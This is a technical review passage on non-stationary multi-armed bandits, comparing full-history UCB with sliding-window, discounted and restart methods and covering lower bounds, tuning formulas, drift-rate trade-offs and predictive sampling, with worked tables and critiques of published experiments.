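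These are worst cases. The rewards have no noise, the arms have identical records when the change comes, and the smaller improvement is sized to match the length of the game. The theorem also applies only to games of at least about 380 rounds for two arms and 870 for four, so it can't explain UCB's results in the 300-round drifting task. Discarding old rewards doesn't fully solve the problem, since Mendelson and Tadmor prove a weaker worst-case bound for every sliding window.

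Tests across many environments better show how full-history agents usually perform, and the results are mixed. Gulati and colleagues also compared their two versions of Thompson sampling in changing environments. Across 16,380 simulated environments, the full-history version lost an average of 0.049 per round, slightly less than the 0.054 lost by the version that could favour recent rewards from the start. In 4,500 runs on reward sequences modelled on earlier research, the full-history version lost 0.216, about 50% more than the other version's 0.141.

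In *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, Chen (2025) tested UCB on nine arms built from film ratings, repeatedly swapping the two best arms with the two worst. After these swaps, UCB with its full history did worse than a version that used a sliding window of recent rewards. Each result averages only three runs, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from UCB's averaging formula when the best arms become the worst.

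### Why efficiency under fixed rewards makes change expensive

Garivier and Moulines prove that part of the problem affects every policy that is as efficient as UCB when rewards stay fixed, so a better formula cannot remove that part without losing that efficiency. Such a policy has logarithmic regret, so it can try a clearly worse arm only about log T times in T rounds.

The argument starts with a game in which nothing changes, divided into periods of equal length. Since the policy rarely tries the losing arm, it must hardly try it at all in at least one period. A second game is identical except that the losing arm becomes the best one during that period and then returns to its old mean. Until the policy tries the arm in that period, it receives the same rewards as in the unchanged game, so it makes the same choices. Even one or two tries may not be enough to tell a real improvement from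 noise. The policy therefore fails to use the better arm for most of the period.

The fewer tries a policy makes, the longer such a period can be. A policy that tries the arm 100 times in a million rounds does so once every 10,000 rounds on average, so an improvement of about that length can come and go almost unnoticed. If it makes only 20 tries, the improvement can last 50,000 rounds. Garivier and Moulines express this as

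regret with the change ≥ C × T / (regret without it)

The constant C depends on the differences between the arms' means and on how easily a single reward reveals the change. If an algorithm's regret is of order log T when the rewards don't change, its regret is at least of order T/log T when they do. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, T/ln T is about 72,000, while √T is 1,000.

Mendelson and Tadmor prove a lower bound for UCB that grows in proportion to T and needs only one breakpoint. Garivier and Moulines's T/log T bound is weaker and its construction uses two breakpoints, but it applies to every policy with logarithmic regret.

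The result concerns growth rates, and the loss it guarantees can be small in practice. Jones and colleagues prove a textbook version for two arms, in which the regret with changes is at least T / (22 × regret without changes) when the number of rounds, T, is large enough. If a policy loses 100 points in a million rounds of fixed rewards, this guarantees only that it will lose at least about 455 points in some game with changes.

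The formula also implies that a policy with higher regret when nothing changes may have lower regret when rewards do change. If its regret is of order √T when nothing changes, the bound for games with changes also drops to order √T. Garivier and Moulines prove that the larger of the two regrets is always at least of order √T, so no policy can improve on that order in both cases.

This trade-off arises even without noise, as in a two-armed game that Zhang (2026) analyses in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*. The agent knows what kind of change to look for. Arm A always gives a reward of ½, while arm B starts at ½ − g and may rise to ½ + g at some unknown round. Trying B once after the rise is enough to reveal it, so the agent only has to decide how often to check.

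Suppose g is 0.2, the game has 10,000 rounds, and the agent checks B with a fixed probability in each round until it sees an improvement. Zhang's formulas give these expected losses:

| Chance of checking B in a round | Loss if B never improves | Upper limit on the loss if B improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 202 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 202 |

An agent that never checks B loses nothing if B stays the same but risks losing 2,000 points if it changes. Checking once every 100 rounds gives up 20 points and limits the loss to 40. Checking more often is wasteful even in games where B improves, because the extra checks before the change lose more points than the faster discovery saves. Zhang proves that no schedule beats this kind of random checking by more than a constant factor in this game. Forced exploration, which schedules trials of every arm,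 also gives up points to detect changes.

How often the agent should check B therefore depends on how likely B is to improve, which the table does not show. If B improves in one game out of a hundred, checking once every 1,000 rounds has an expected loss of at most about 4 points, compared with up to 20 for never checking and about 20 for checking every 100 rounds. UCB has no setting for this probability, and its checks become rarer over time at a rate that suits fixed rewards.

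The trade-off disappears if rewards can only fall. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* presents a UCB variant for this case. It calculates one score from an arm's last reward, another from its last two, and so on through its whole history, then uses the lowest. A recent drop shows up in the short averages, so old successes can't keep the score high. Neglected arms don't need to be rechecked because they can't have improved. The variant keeps regret logarithmic within each stretch between breakpoints, without needing to be given their timing in advance. Standard UCB's slow average can therefore be fixed, but any policy that rarely tries an arm still risks missing an improvement when rewards can rise.

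The same paper cites a similar result for games in which all arms change at the same moment. In those games, the agent can detect a change in every arm from the one it is playing.

An agent can also avoid most of the loss by settling for a good enough arm. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) studies this case, counting regret only when the chosen arm's mean is below a set standard. If some arm always meets the standard and rewards are fixed, total regret can stay below a constant however long the game lasts. With even one change, this is no longer possible in general, but the best achievable regret grows only in proportion to log T for each stretch between changes. That is far less than √T, probably because an agent whose current arm is still good enough incurs no regret by missing a better one.

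## How does the length of the memory window set the speed of adaptation?

Standard UCB is slow to switch away from a favoured arm whose rewards are falling, because it averages every reward the arm has given. Garivier and Moulines analysed two remedies. A sliding window drops rewards older than τ rounds, and a discount slightly reduces each reward's weight every round. An agent with a shorter memory adapts faster, but it has to keep relearning the rewards of arms that haven't changed.

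### Two ways to forget

For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines give sliding-window UCB this score:

score = average reward over the last τ rounds + √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / N)

N is the number of times the agent tried the arm in those τ rounds, and the constant ξ sets the size of the bonus. With ξ = 2, the bonus equals the standard UCB bonus until the window fills.

Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, gives a reward from k rounds ago a weight of γᵏ, where γ is slightly less than 1:

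score = weighted average reward + 2√(ξ ln n / N)

Here N is the total weight of the arm's past rewards, and n is the sum of N over all arms. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), n can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). This limit is the agent's effective memory in rounds, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Older rounds still count, and in a long game the latest 100 rounds carry only about 63% of the weight.

Take the earlier example of an arm that averaged 0.7 over 500 plays before its mean dropped, with a rival at 0.5. If the agent keeps playing the arm and rewards have no noise, the arm's average falls to 0.5 after roughly this many rounds:

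| New mean | Full history | Window of 100 rounds | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2,000 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 50 | 69 |
| 0 | 200 | 29 | 33 |

With a window of length τ, the delay before an arm's average falls to its rival's mean is τ(a − c)/(a − b), where a is the arm's old mean, b is its new mean and c is the rival's mean. If b is below c, the delay is shorter than τ, however long the arm did well before. Discounting takes twice as long as the window to reveal the smallest drop, because some weight always remains on the old rewards.

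Forgetting also limits how long an improvement in a neglected arm can go unseen. In Mendelson and Tadmor's version of sliding-window UCB, an arm with no tries left in the window gets an infinite score, so the agent has to try it again. The gap between tries therefore can't be much longer than τ rounds, whereas under standard UCB it can grow to thousands of rounds. Under discounting, a neglected arm's average stays the same, but its weight N shrinks every round. At γ = 0.99, N halves every 69 rounds, which raises the arm's bonus by about 40% if n, the total weight across all arms, is steady.

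### The first τ rounds

Until the game is more than τ rounds old, a window of τ rounds drops nothing, so the agent makes the same choices as a UCB agent with the same bonus. A long window therefore limits how long the earliest commitment can last but does not prevent it. In the 300-round drifting task, UCB's exploitation rate peaked near round 50, so a window of 50 rounds or more could not have changed the agent's choices before the peak.

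Discounting acts from the beginning, but gently. At γ = 0.99, the first reward still has a weight of 0.61 at round 50.

A window that grows during the game can start forgetting much earlier. Wei and Srivastava (2018), in *On Distributed Multi-player Multiarmed Bandit Problems in Abruptly Changing Environment*, describe such a variant, SW-UCB#, whose window at round t is

window = min(λtᵅ, t), rounded up to a whole number

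The exponent α depends on how fast the number of breakpoints grows with the length of the game. If that number stays bounded, α is ½. With α = ½ and λ = 4, for example, the agent starts to forget after round 16, and its window grows from 29 rounds at round 50 to 400 rounds at round 10,000.

Wei and Srivastava extend the method to several players who get no reward when they pick the same arm. They prove that the group's regret is at most of order √T ln T when the number of breakpoints stays bounded and the gaps between arms don't shrink. That is close to the guarantee for a well-chosen fixed window, so starting to forget early adds little regret in the long run. In the opening rounds, though, a window of 29 rounds shared among four arms holds only about seven rewards for each, which is a small sample if the rewards are noisy.

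### Stale data against relearning

The best window balances two losses. Suppose the best arm's mean is D higher than a losing arm's. The agent keeps trying the losing arm until its bonus is smaller than D, which takes about 2 ln τ / D² tries with the standard bonus. With full history, the agent makes these tries once and adds a few more as the logarithm grows. With a window, it has to make them again every τ rounds, because the old ones drop out. Over T rounds, relearning therefore costs about

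D × (2 ln τ / D²) × (T/τ) = 2T ln τ / (Dτ)

The other loss comes from stale data. After a breakpoint, the last outdated reward takes τ rounds to leave the window. In the worst case, the agent plays the wrong arm in all of those rounds, for a loss of Dτ per breakpoint.

For two arms with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the two formulas give these losses:

| Window | Relearning | Stale data, per breakpoint | Total, 1 breakpoint | Total, 4 breakpoints |
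|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,842 | up to 50 | 1,892 | 2,042 |
| 300 | 760 | up to 150 | 910 | 1,360 |
| 600 | 426 | up to 300 | 726 | 1,626 |
| 1,000 | 276 | up to 500 | 776 | 2,276 |

The best of these windows is 600 rounds for one breakpoint and 300 for four. With one breakpoint, a window of 1,000 rounds is only slightly worse than one of 600, but a window of 100 more than doubles the loss.

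Garivier and Moulines prove an upper bound with the same two parts. The agent plays a losing arm at most about

C × T ln τ / τ + τ × (number of breakpoints)

times, plus a small term of order (ln τ)². C depends mainly on 1/D², where D is the smallest gap between that arm and the best one at any time when it isn't the best. To balance the two parts, they recommend these settings for rewards between 0 and 1:

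τ = 2√(T ln T / number of breakpoints)

γ = 1 − ¼√(number of breakpoints / T)

For a game of 10,000 rounds, the formulas give:

| Breakpoints | Window τ | Discount γ | Effective memory under discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 607 | 0.9975 | 400 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.995 | 200 |
| 16 | 152 | 0.99 | 100 |

If there are four times as many breakpoints, the memory should be half as long. With these settings, a losing arm is played at most on the order of √(ΥT ln T) times with the window and √(ΥT) ln T times with the discount, where Υ is the number of breakpoints. Both bounds are within logarithmic factors of √T, and no policy can achieve a lower order than √T in every game.

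The formulas require the agent to know the length of the game and the number of breakpoints. For a 300-round game with one breakpoint, they give a window of 83 rounds, so even a well-tuned window would not remove a peak at round 50.

If changes occur at a steady rate, the best window no longer grows with the length of the game, T. For one change per 1,000 rounds, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives a window of about 166 rounds. Regret then grows in proportion to T, because each change adds some regret. When means drift gradually, the best window depends on the drift rate rather than the number of breakpoints.

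### Why no window suits every game

The recommended settings don't depend on the gap between arms, which the agent doesn't know in advance. If the gap in the example above were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the losing arm would need about 1,280 tries before its bonus fell below the gap. The window holds only 607 rounds, so the agent would never collect enough evidence to settle on the better arm.

Mendelson and Tadmor use this weakness to prove that no choice of window avoids a substantial worst-case loss, even if the rewards change at most once. For K arms and any window from K to T rounds,

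worst-case regret ≥ (1/20) × min(T, (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3))

The proof uses one game that is hard for short windows and another that is hard for long ones.

In the first game, one arm always gives a small reward and the others always give 0. With two arms and a window of 607 rounds, the hard gap between their rewards is about 0.22. The agent can prefer the better arm only while at least 15% of the plays in its window are of the worse one, because below that share the worse arm's bonus outweighs the gap. Old plays keep dropping out of the window, so the agent has to keep playing the worse arm in about 15% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, it loses about 330 points. Standard UCB would lose about 60, because it needs to learn the difference only once.

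The second game is the earlier trap for standard UCB, with the timing and the smaller reward adjusted to the window. For a window of 607 rounds and two arms, both arms give a reward of 0 for 160 rounds, and then one gives 1 and the other 0.4. An agent that picks the 0.4 arm at the change stays with it until the old zeros start to leave the window, after round 607. It loses 0.6 points in each of about 450 rounds. The agent has a 50% chance of picking that arm, so the expected loss is about 130 points.

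Lengthening the window reduces the first loss and increases the second. The following figures come from the same calculations for two arms and 10,000 rounds, with the gap or the timing of the change adjusted to suit each window:

| Window | Loss in the small-gap game | Loss in the one-change game |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 680 | 10 |
| 300 | 440 | 50 |
| 607 | 330 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 260 | 250 |
| 3,000 | 160 | 940 |

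Someone who sets up the game after seeing the window length can always impose the larger of the two losses, so the best window is about 1,000 rounds, where the losses are nearly equal. In general, the first loss is of order T√(K ln τ / τ) and the second is of order τ. Setting them equal gives the T^(2/3) in the theorem.

Other algorithms can do better on the same class of games, at least in theory. EXP3.S picks arms at random, favouring those that have given high rewards, and keeps every arm's probability high enough to recover. With at most one change, its regret is at most of order √(KT ln(KT)). If a game becomes a thousand times longer, T^(2/3) grows 100-fold, but √T grows only about 32-fold.

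This advantage may not matter at realistic lengths. With two arms and the constants from the two proofs, the lower bound for sliding windows exceeds the upper bound for EXP3.S only in games of more than a trillion rounds. The theorem does show that the T^(2/3) growth is inherent to the sliding window. Earlier proofs for forgetting policies also gave T^(2/3), but loose analysis could have produced that rate.

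The theorem is compatible with Garivier and Moulines's bound of order √(T ln T) for a fixed number of breakpoints, because the two results treat the gap between arms differently. Garivier and Moulines fix the gap first and then let the game get longer, so with a large enough window the algorithm can eventually tell the arms apart. Their bound contains 1/D², so it becomes very weak when the gap D is small. Mendelson and Tadmor let the gap depend on the window and the length of the game. The gap stays the same throughout any one game, but it is smaller in longer games with longer windows. Anyone who knows that the gaps are large can therefore rely on the older result, but someone who doesn't know how close the arms might be should use a longer window than the formula gives.

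### Do windows and discounts work in tests?

In Garivier and Moulines's simulations, the two methods performed almost equally well. In one test, the earlier three-armed game, arm 3 is best only between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. Garivier and Moulines used a window of about 1,214 rounds and a discount of 0.9975, which are somewhat longer memories than their formulas give for two changes. After each change, both methods wasted much less time than EXP3.S, which was also tuned to the number of changes. Standard UCB did best before the first change.

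Both methods recovered sooner than standard UCB after arm 3's rewards fell because their averages dropped faster. If the agent kept playing arm 3, the arm's average would drop to arm 1's mean after about 970 rounds with the window and 640 with the discount, compared with more than 7,000 for standard UCB.

In their second game, one arm's expected reward stayed at 0.5 while the other's moved smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9. The windowed and discounted algorithms again performed almost identically and followed the cycles. EXP3.S followed them less well, and UCB failed to identify the current best arm.

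Chen reached a very different conclusion in 2025, finding that windows work but that discounting suffers from "a fundamental learning failure". These are the total regrets after 100,000 rounds in the film-rating test, where rewards are ratings from 1 to 5 stars:

| Algorithm | No changes | Four abrupt changes | Two gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard UCB | 4,718 | 5,763 | 5,612 |
| Discounted UCB | 5,289 | 6,377 | 6,126 |
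| Sliding-window UCB | 1,525 | 4,299 | 2,473 |
| Higher of the discounted and windowed scores | 2,105 | 2,511 | 3,187 |

Chen argues that discounted UCB keeps trying bad arms forever because its exploration bonus never shrinks to zero. This is correct, since an arm's total weight can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). But Garivier and Moulines's sliding window has the same property, because an arm can't have more than τ tries in a window of τ rounds, so this property can't explain why one method failed and the other did well. In the small-gap game, an agent with a fixed window keeps losing reward as it relearns the arms, even if nothing changes.

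Tuning is one possible explanation. Chen set the window length using the number of changes in each test, and acknowledges that this gave the window method an "oracle-like" advantage. The paper doesn't report the discount factor, so it's unclear whether discounting had a similar advantage.

But better tuning might not have helped discounting much. Its regret with no changes was about 0.05 stars per round. If the agent was choosing almost at random, the average arm was about that far below the best one. Garivier and Moulines's formula, adjusted for rewards of up to 5, gives an effective memory of about 3,200 rounds for four changes. That is about 350 ratings for each of the nine arms, which would still leave a standard-sized bonus of about 0.2 stars. Any memory short enough to follow the changes would have been too short to tell such similar arms apart.

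Standard UCB has much the same problem. Its bonus would fall to 0.05 stars only after about 8,000 tries of each arm, which would take more than 70,000 rounds. This is consistent with discounting having only 9–12% more regret than standard UCB in the three tests. We still need to explain why the window did so much better than both, even when the rewards didn't change and forgetting had no benefit.

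The likely reason is that Chen used a different kind of window. In Garivier and Moulines's version, all arms share one window of τ rounds, so a neglected arm's old rewards drop out. Chen gave each arm its own queue, which holds that arm's latest τ rewards however old they are. Once the leading arm's queue is full, playing that arm again doesn't change any of the counts in the formula, so the other arms' bonuses stop growing. The agent then returns to them only if the leader's recent average falls. As a result, it explores much less than the other two algorithms, which is an advantage when the gaps between arms are small and the rewards don't change.

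The tests with changes also suited per-arm queues. The best arms became the worst, so an agent playing one of them got lower rewards after the change. Per-arm queues would have done worse if a neglected arm had improved while the leader stayed the same. Nothing would have prompted the agent to try another arm, and the neglected arm's outdated rewards would have stayed in its queue indefinitely.

Tuning therefore explains at most part of the disagreement. Garivier and Moulines compared two methods that keep exploring, on arms with gaps of at least 0.1 in their first game. Chen compared a method that nearly stops exploring with two that keep exploring, on arms that were probably much closer relative to the noise in their rewards.

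Chen's second dataset, taken from a fashion retailer's logs, has 80 arms and rewards of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The window did best again, with a regret of 1,772 after four abrupt changes, against 2,180 for standard UCB and 2,189 for discounting. With no changes, all three were between 2,157 and 2,183. Chen attributes this to low click rates, which make differences between arms hard to detect in the noise. The number of arms probably also mattered. If an agent divides 100,000 rounds evenly among 80 arms, each gets 1,250 tries, and the standard UCB bonus is still about 0.14. The algorithms lost only about 0.02 per round, so the bonus was probably several times larger than the typical gap between arms, and none of the agents had enough rounds to stop exploring.

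### Windows inside larger systems

In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) used a windowed bandit to control another learning system. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. At the start of each episode, the bandit chose one of 32 settings, which determined how strongly the agent sought out new situations and how much it valued distant rewards. The bandit's reward was the agent's score in that episode.

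These rewards change because the agent improves with training, and a setting that helps a beginner may hold back an expert. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues rejected standard UCB for this reason. They used a window of 160 episodes during training, with half of the choices made at random, and a window of 3,600 episodes for evaluation, with 1% made at random. With 32 settings to choose from, the training window held only five episodes per setting on average. Random choices supplied about half of these, so the controller didn't depend on the UCB bonus to revisit neglected settings.

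Adding such a controller to R2D2, an older agent, raised the number of games in which the agent beat the human benchmark from 52 to 54. On ten especially difficult games, the controller raised the average score, capped at human level, by nearly 20 percentage points. Because these comparisons are between agents with and without a controller, they show the value of adjusting the settings during training but don't separate the effect of the window from that of the whole controller.

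*BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) directly compares a memory window with full history. It used bandits to choose which of four language models should write the next program in a search for better solutions to optimisation problems. Two of the arms were Gemma models and two were Gemini models, and each search had a budget of 1,000 calls. Rewards change during a search because each model builds on programs that other models have already improved.

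The table shows the average result over three problems, where lower is better, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ballad | 6.13 (0.17) |
| Standard UCB | 6.24 (0.36) |
| Sliding-window UCB | 6.31 (0.09) |
| Random choice | 6.38 (0.36) |
| Thompson sampling | 6.52 (0.07) |

Standard UCB did slightly better than the sliding window, even though the rewards were changing. With only three runs per method, the difference is well within the noise. Random choice beat the window on two of the three problems, so the choice of model may have mattered too little for this test to reveal much about memory.

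Sparse rewards also left little information in a window. In the UCB and Thompson sampling baselines, a model earned a reward only if its program beat the median of the best programs found so far. Verma and colleagues point out that most rewards are therefore zero once progress slows. A short window can then contain only zeros for every arm, while an agent with full history still has a record of which models were useful earlier.

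Ballad keeps most of its history, scoring each model mainly on the best programs that model has produced at any point in the search. Only one part of the score is limited to a window of the last 25 rounds, and that part gives a model credit when later programs build successfully on its work. Removing it worsened the average result only from 6.13 to 6.16. Because only the best program found in the search counts, a model that once produced an excellent program may be worth calling again even if its recent results are poor.

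## How does the rate of drift change the right amount of memory and exploration?

Under gradual drift, every past reward is slightly out of date. Averaging over more rounds makes an agent's estimate of an arm less noisy but also less current, and the best number of rounds to average over depends on the drift rate. The drift rate also affects how often the agent should try other arms, although faster drift doesn't always call for more exploration.

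### The best window under steady drift

Suppose an agent plays one arm every round, the arm's mean falls by v per round, and each reward has noise with a standard deviation of σ. The average of the last τ rewards reflects the arm as it was about τ/2 rounds ago, so it is too high by about vτ/2. Noise adds an error with variance σ²/τ. Together, these give

expected squared error = (vτ/2)² + σ²/τ

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest at

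best τ = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3)

With σ = 0.5, which is the noise in a click-or-no-click reward with a mean near 0.5, the formula gives:

| Drift per round | Best window | Error from lag | Error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.148 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| 0.0001 | 368 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.032 |

When drift is ten times slower, the best window is only 4.6 times longer and the error falls by about half. The exact length is not critical, since at a drift of 0.001 a window half the best length raises the typical error by 19%, and one twice the best length raises it by 29%.

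The window has to be longer if the agent plays the arm less often. If the agent plays an arm in one round out of four, the best window at a drift of 0.001 is 126 rounds, which contain about 31 of that arm's rewards.

A fixed learning rate of 2/τ balances lag and noise in almost the same way as a window of τ rounds. This fits Garivier and Moulines's game with a smoothly moving arm, where windowed and discounted UCB performed almost identically.

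Using the full history can make an agent switch arms too late. For example, if one arm's mean starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.001 per round while another arm's mean stays at 0.5, the second arm becomes better after 200 rounds. Leaving noise aside, a greedy agent with full history switches only after 400 rounds, because its average for the falling arm equals that arm's mean halfway through the history. It loses about 20 points through this delay. With a window of 79 rounds, the agent switches about 40 rounds late and loses less than 1 point.

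### How random drift sets the learning rate

Steady drift is a special case, and an agent that knew about it could fit a line to the rewards and remove the lag. In the four-armed drifting task, the means move at random, so past movement says little about the next step. The right tool is then the Kalman filter, in which a variance, P, measures the uncertainty about each arm's mean. Chakroun and colleagues give the steps for this task:

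1. For the arm just played, set the learning rate to P / (P + noise variance).
2. Move that arm's estimate by the learning rate times the error, and multiply its P by (1 − learning rate).
3. For every arm, move the estimate 1.64% of the way towards 50, multiply P by 0.9836², and add the drift variance.

The learning rate is high when the agent is uncertain and rewards are reliable. If the agent keeps playing one arm, each reward reduces its uncertainty about that arm (P) and each round of drift raises it again, until the two effects balance. With standard deviations of 4 for noise and 2.8 for drift, the learning rate settles at 0.49. If 4 and 2.8 were variances, as Zhang and colleagues have them, it would settle at 0.55. These rates are close because the steady rate depends mainly on the ratio of drift to noise, so confusing standard deviations with variances here hardly changes how quickly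 an ideal tracker learns.

At a learning rate of 0.49, each reward counts about half as much as the one after it, and the last four make up 92% of the estimate. Standard UCB weighs all rewards equally, so after 100 plays of an arm the last four make up 4%. If an arm's estimate is 70 after 50 plays and the next reward is 60, the filter lowers the estimate by about 5 points, while a plain average falls by 0.2.

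Slower drift requires a much lower learning rate. If the means moved at random without any pull towards 50, the best learning rate would be about 0.095 for a drift of 0.4 points per round and about 0.01 for a drift of 0.04 points. Memory therefore grows almost tenfold when random drift is ten times slower, compared with 4.6 times for steady drift. Random steps partly cancel out, so old rewards stay useful for longer than under steady drift.

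The filter also tracks what happens to arms the agent ignores. Suppose the agent tries an arm once and estimates its mean at 40:

| Rounds since the trial | Expected mean | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 41 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 42 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 43 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 46 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 48 | 15.3 |

After 20 rounds, about half of the variance that the trial removed has returned. Uncertainty eventually levels off at 15.5, its value before the trial, because the pull towards 50 limits how far an arm's mean can wander. Standard UCB, by contrast, keeps the arm's average at 40, and if the agent ignores the arm from round 50 to round 150, the arm's exploration bonus rises by only 13%.

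### A budget for total movement

The Kalman filter needs a model of how the means move. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, assume much less. They only cap the total movement, which they call the variation budget:

V ≥ Σₜ (largest change in any arm's mean between round t and round t + 1)

An ad whose click rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 uses 0.4 of the budget, whether the drop happens overnight or over a thousand visitors. For K arms and T rounds, Besbes and colleagues prove that the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

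(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

apart from a small factor that depends on the number of arms. The lower bound comes from a game divided into equal periods. In each period, one randomly chosen arm is slightly better than the rest. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 1, the periods last 585 rounds and the better arm leads by 0.058. Even if the agent splits a whole period evenly between the arms, the lead is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference between their averages. By the time the agent has a reasonable idea of which arm is better, the next period begins and its evidence is worthless.

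This also explains why a movement budget is harder to handle than a fixed number of breakpoints, for which regret can be of order √T. The same budget allows either one large change, which is easy to notice, or many small ones, which are harder to notice.

The policy that Besbes and colleagues analyse discards all its data and restarts at fixed intervals. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, apply the same kind of restart to a variant of UCB and match the lower bound's order exactly. They point out that discarding the whole history is wasteful, because regret builds up quickly around each restart, and they also analyse windowed and discounted versions. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, derive a discount factor for problems in which rewards depend on features of each option, which include ordinary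 arms as a special case.

As drift slows, all of these methods lengthen memory at the same rate. The next table shows their settings for two arms when only one arm moves at a time. The last column gives the regret per round, ignoring constant factors.

| Average movement per round | Wei and Srivastava's restart interval | Effective memory under Russac and colleagues' discount | Regret per round |
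|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28 | 34 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 126 | 159 | 0.13 |
| 0.0001 | 585 | 737 | 0.06 |

The intervals are longer than the best windows for a single arm, but both grow by a factor of 4.6 with each tenfold slowdown in drift. Each slowdown also cuts the regret per round by about half, as it did the estimation error.

If the budget stays fixed as the number of rounds T grows, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but if the means keep moving at the same rate, both the budget and the regret grow with T. In the worst case, no policy can then bring the average loss towards zero, so a steady loss under steady drift is not in itself evidence of over-commitment.

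Besbes and colleagues checked these growth rates in simulations with two arms whose means rose and fell in waves. With a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew as √T, regret grew roughly as T^0.92, faster than the predicted T^0.83. Those games had at most 40,000 rounds, which may be too few for the predicted rate to appear.

The theory gives little information about how much an agent will lose in a particular game. With the constants from Wei and Srivastava's proof, the upper bound for two arms, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 1 is about 32,000 points, which is more than an agent could lose. The agent also needs to know the budget to use the formulas. In simulations in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018), a method called BOB had much lower regret than sliding-window UCB when the agent did not know the budget.

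### When information expires too soon to use

Shorter memory usually means more exploration, because the agent has to relearn the arms it has forgotten. Sometimes, though, the information expires before the agent can use it. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with two coins that pay a dollar for each head. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but each round it has a 99% chance of being replaced by a new coin drawn the same way.

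Tossing the second coin reveals its value, but that coin will probably be gone by the next round. The best policy is therefore to toss the first coin every time, which earns 99 cents per round. Thompson sampling draws a possible value for the second coin and plays that coin when the draw is 1, which happens about half the time. As a result, Thompson sampling earns at most 75 cents per round. Windows and discounts don't solve this, because they change how the agent estimates the coin's current value without affecting whether that value is worth knowing.

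A simple calculation shows that trying an uncertain option is worth less when options change more often. Suppose the first coin yields 0.8 points per toss on average and the agent knows nothing about the second coin's current state. Tossing the second coin yields 0.3 points less on average, but if it lands heads, the agent can stay with it until the first tail. If the chance of replacement is 1 in 100 per round, the toss gains about 19 points overall in a long game. At 1 in 10 it gains 1.2 points, and at 1 in 4 it gains nothing. If replacement is more frequent than that, the agent should ignore the second coin.

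Liu and colleagues' predictive sampling builds this consideration into Thompson sampling. In each round, the agent draws a possible sequence of future rewards for every arm, computes each arm's expected current reward given that future, and plays the arm with the highest estimate. For an arm that changes slowly, future rewards reveal a lot about the current one, so the estimate varies widely from draw to draw and the arm gets explored. For the frequently replaced coin, future rewards reveal almost nothing about the current one. Its estimate always lies between 0.245 and 0.755, so the agent never switches away from the 0.99 coin. When rewards are fixed, the method makes the same choices as Thompson sampling.

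Liu and colleagues also give an exact formula for means that drift at random around a long-run average. Applied to an arm with the same noise and long-run spread as in the four-armed task, it gives the following standard deviations for a draw after long neglect:

| Time for half of a deviation to disappear | Thompson sampling | Predictive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 42 rounds (the four-armed task) | 15.5 | 15.0 |
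| 6.6 rounds | 15.5 | 13.6 |
| 1 round | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 rounds | 15.5 | 1.5 |

In the four-armed task, the case for trying a neglected arm is almost equally strong under both methods. So a player in this task can't justify ignoring the other arms on the grounds that information goes out of date quickly.

In simulations with two drifting arms, predictive sampling collected more reward than Thompson sampling at every drift rate that Liu and colleagues tried. The comparison was fair because both methods were given the exact model of how the means moved. In further tests, predictive sampling also beat discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB and a restarting policy. In one of these tests, one arm had the higher long-run mean but changed very quickly, while the other changed slowly. The other methods designed for changing rewards often played the slow arm whether or not it was currently good, while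 predictive sampling played it less, and mostly when its mean was high.

The comparison with UCB is less convincing. Liu and colleagues set the window and discount using Garivier and Moulines's formulas, which depend on the number of breakpoints. Under continuous drift, every round could count as a breakpoint. If Liu and colleagues counted this way, the formulas would give a window of under six rounds for a 2,000-round game, and UCB would hardly ever stop exploring.

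Predictive sampling needs a model of how rewards change, which an agent may not have. If an arm's rewards have no noise and its mean is redrawn at fixed intervals, a single future reward usually reveals the current mean exactly. The method then explores about as much as Thompson sampling, even if the mean is about to change. In a version with a 0.9 coin, the theory guarantees an advantage over Thompson sampling only when the chance of replacement is above 85% per round.

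### Does very fast change count as change?

At the extreme, a new coin replaces the second one every round. Liu and colleagues showed that the usual definition of a non-stationary bandit classifies this arm as both stationary and non-stationary, though its rewards are the same under either description. The description an agent uses affects how it behaves. An agent that treats the chance of heads as a fixed 50% never prefers this coin to one that pays 0.8, while a version of Thompson sampling that tries to track the hidden coin plays the changing coin at least half the time.

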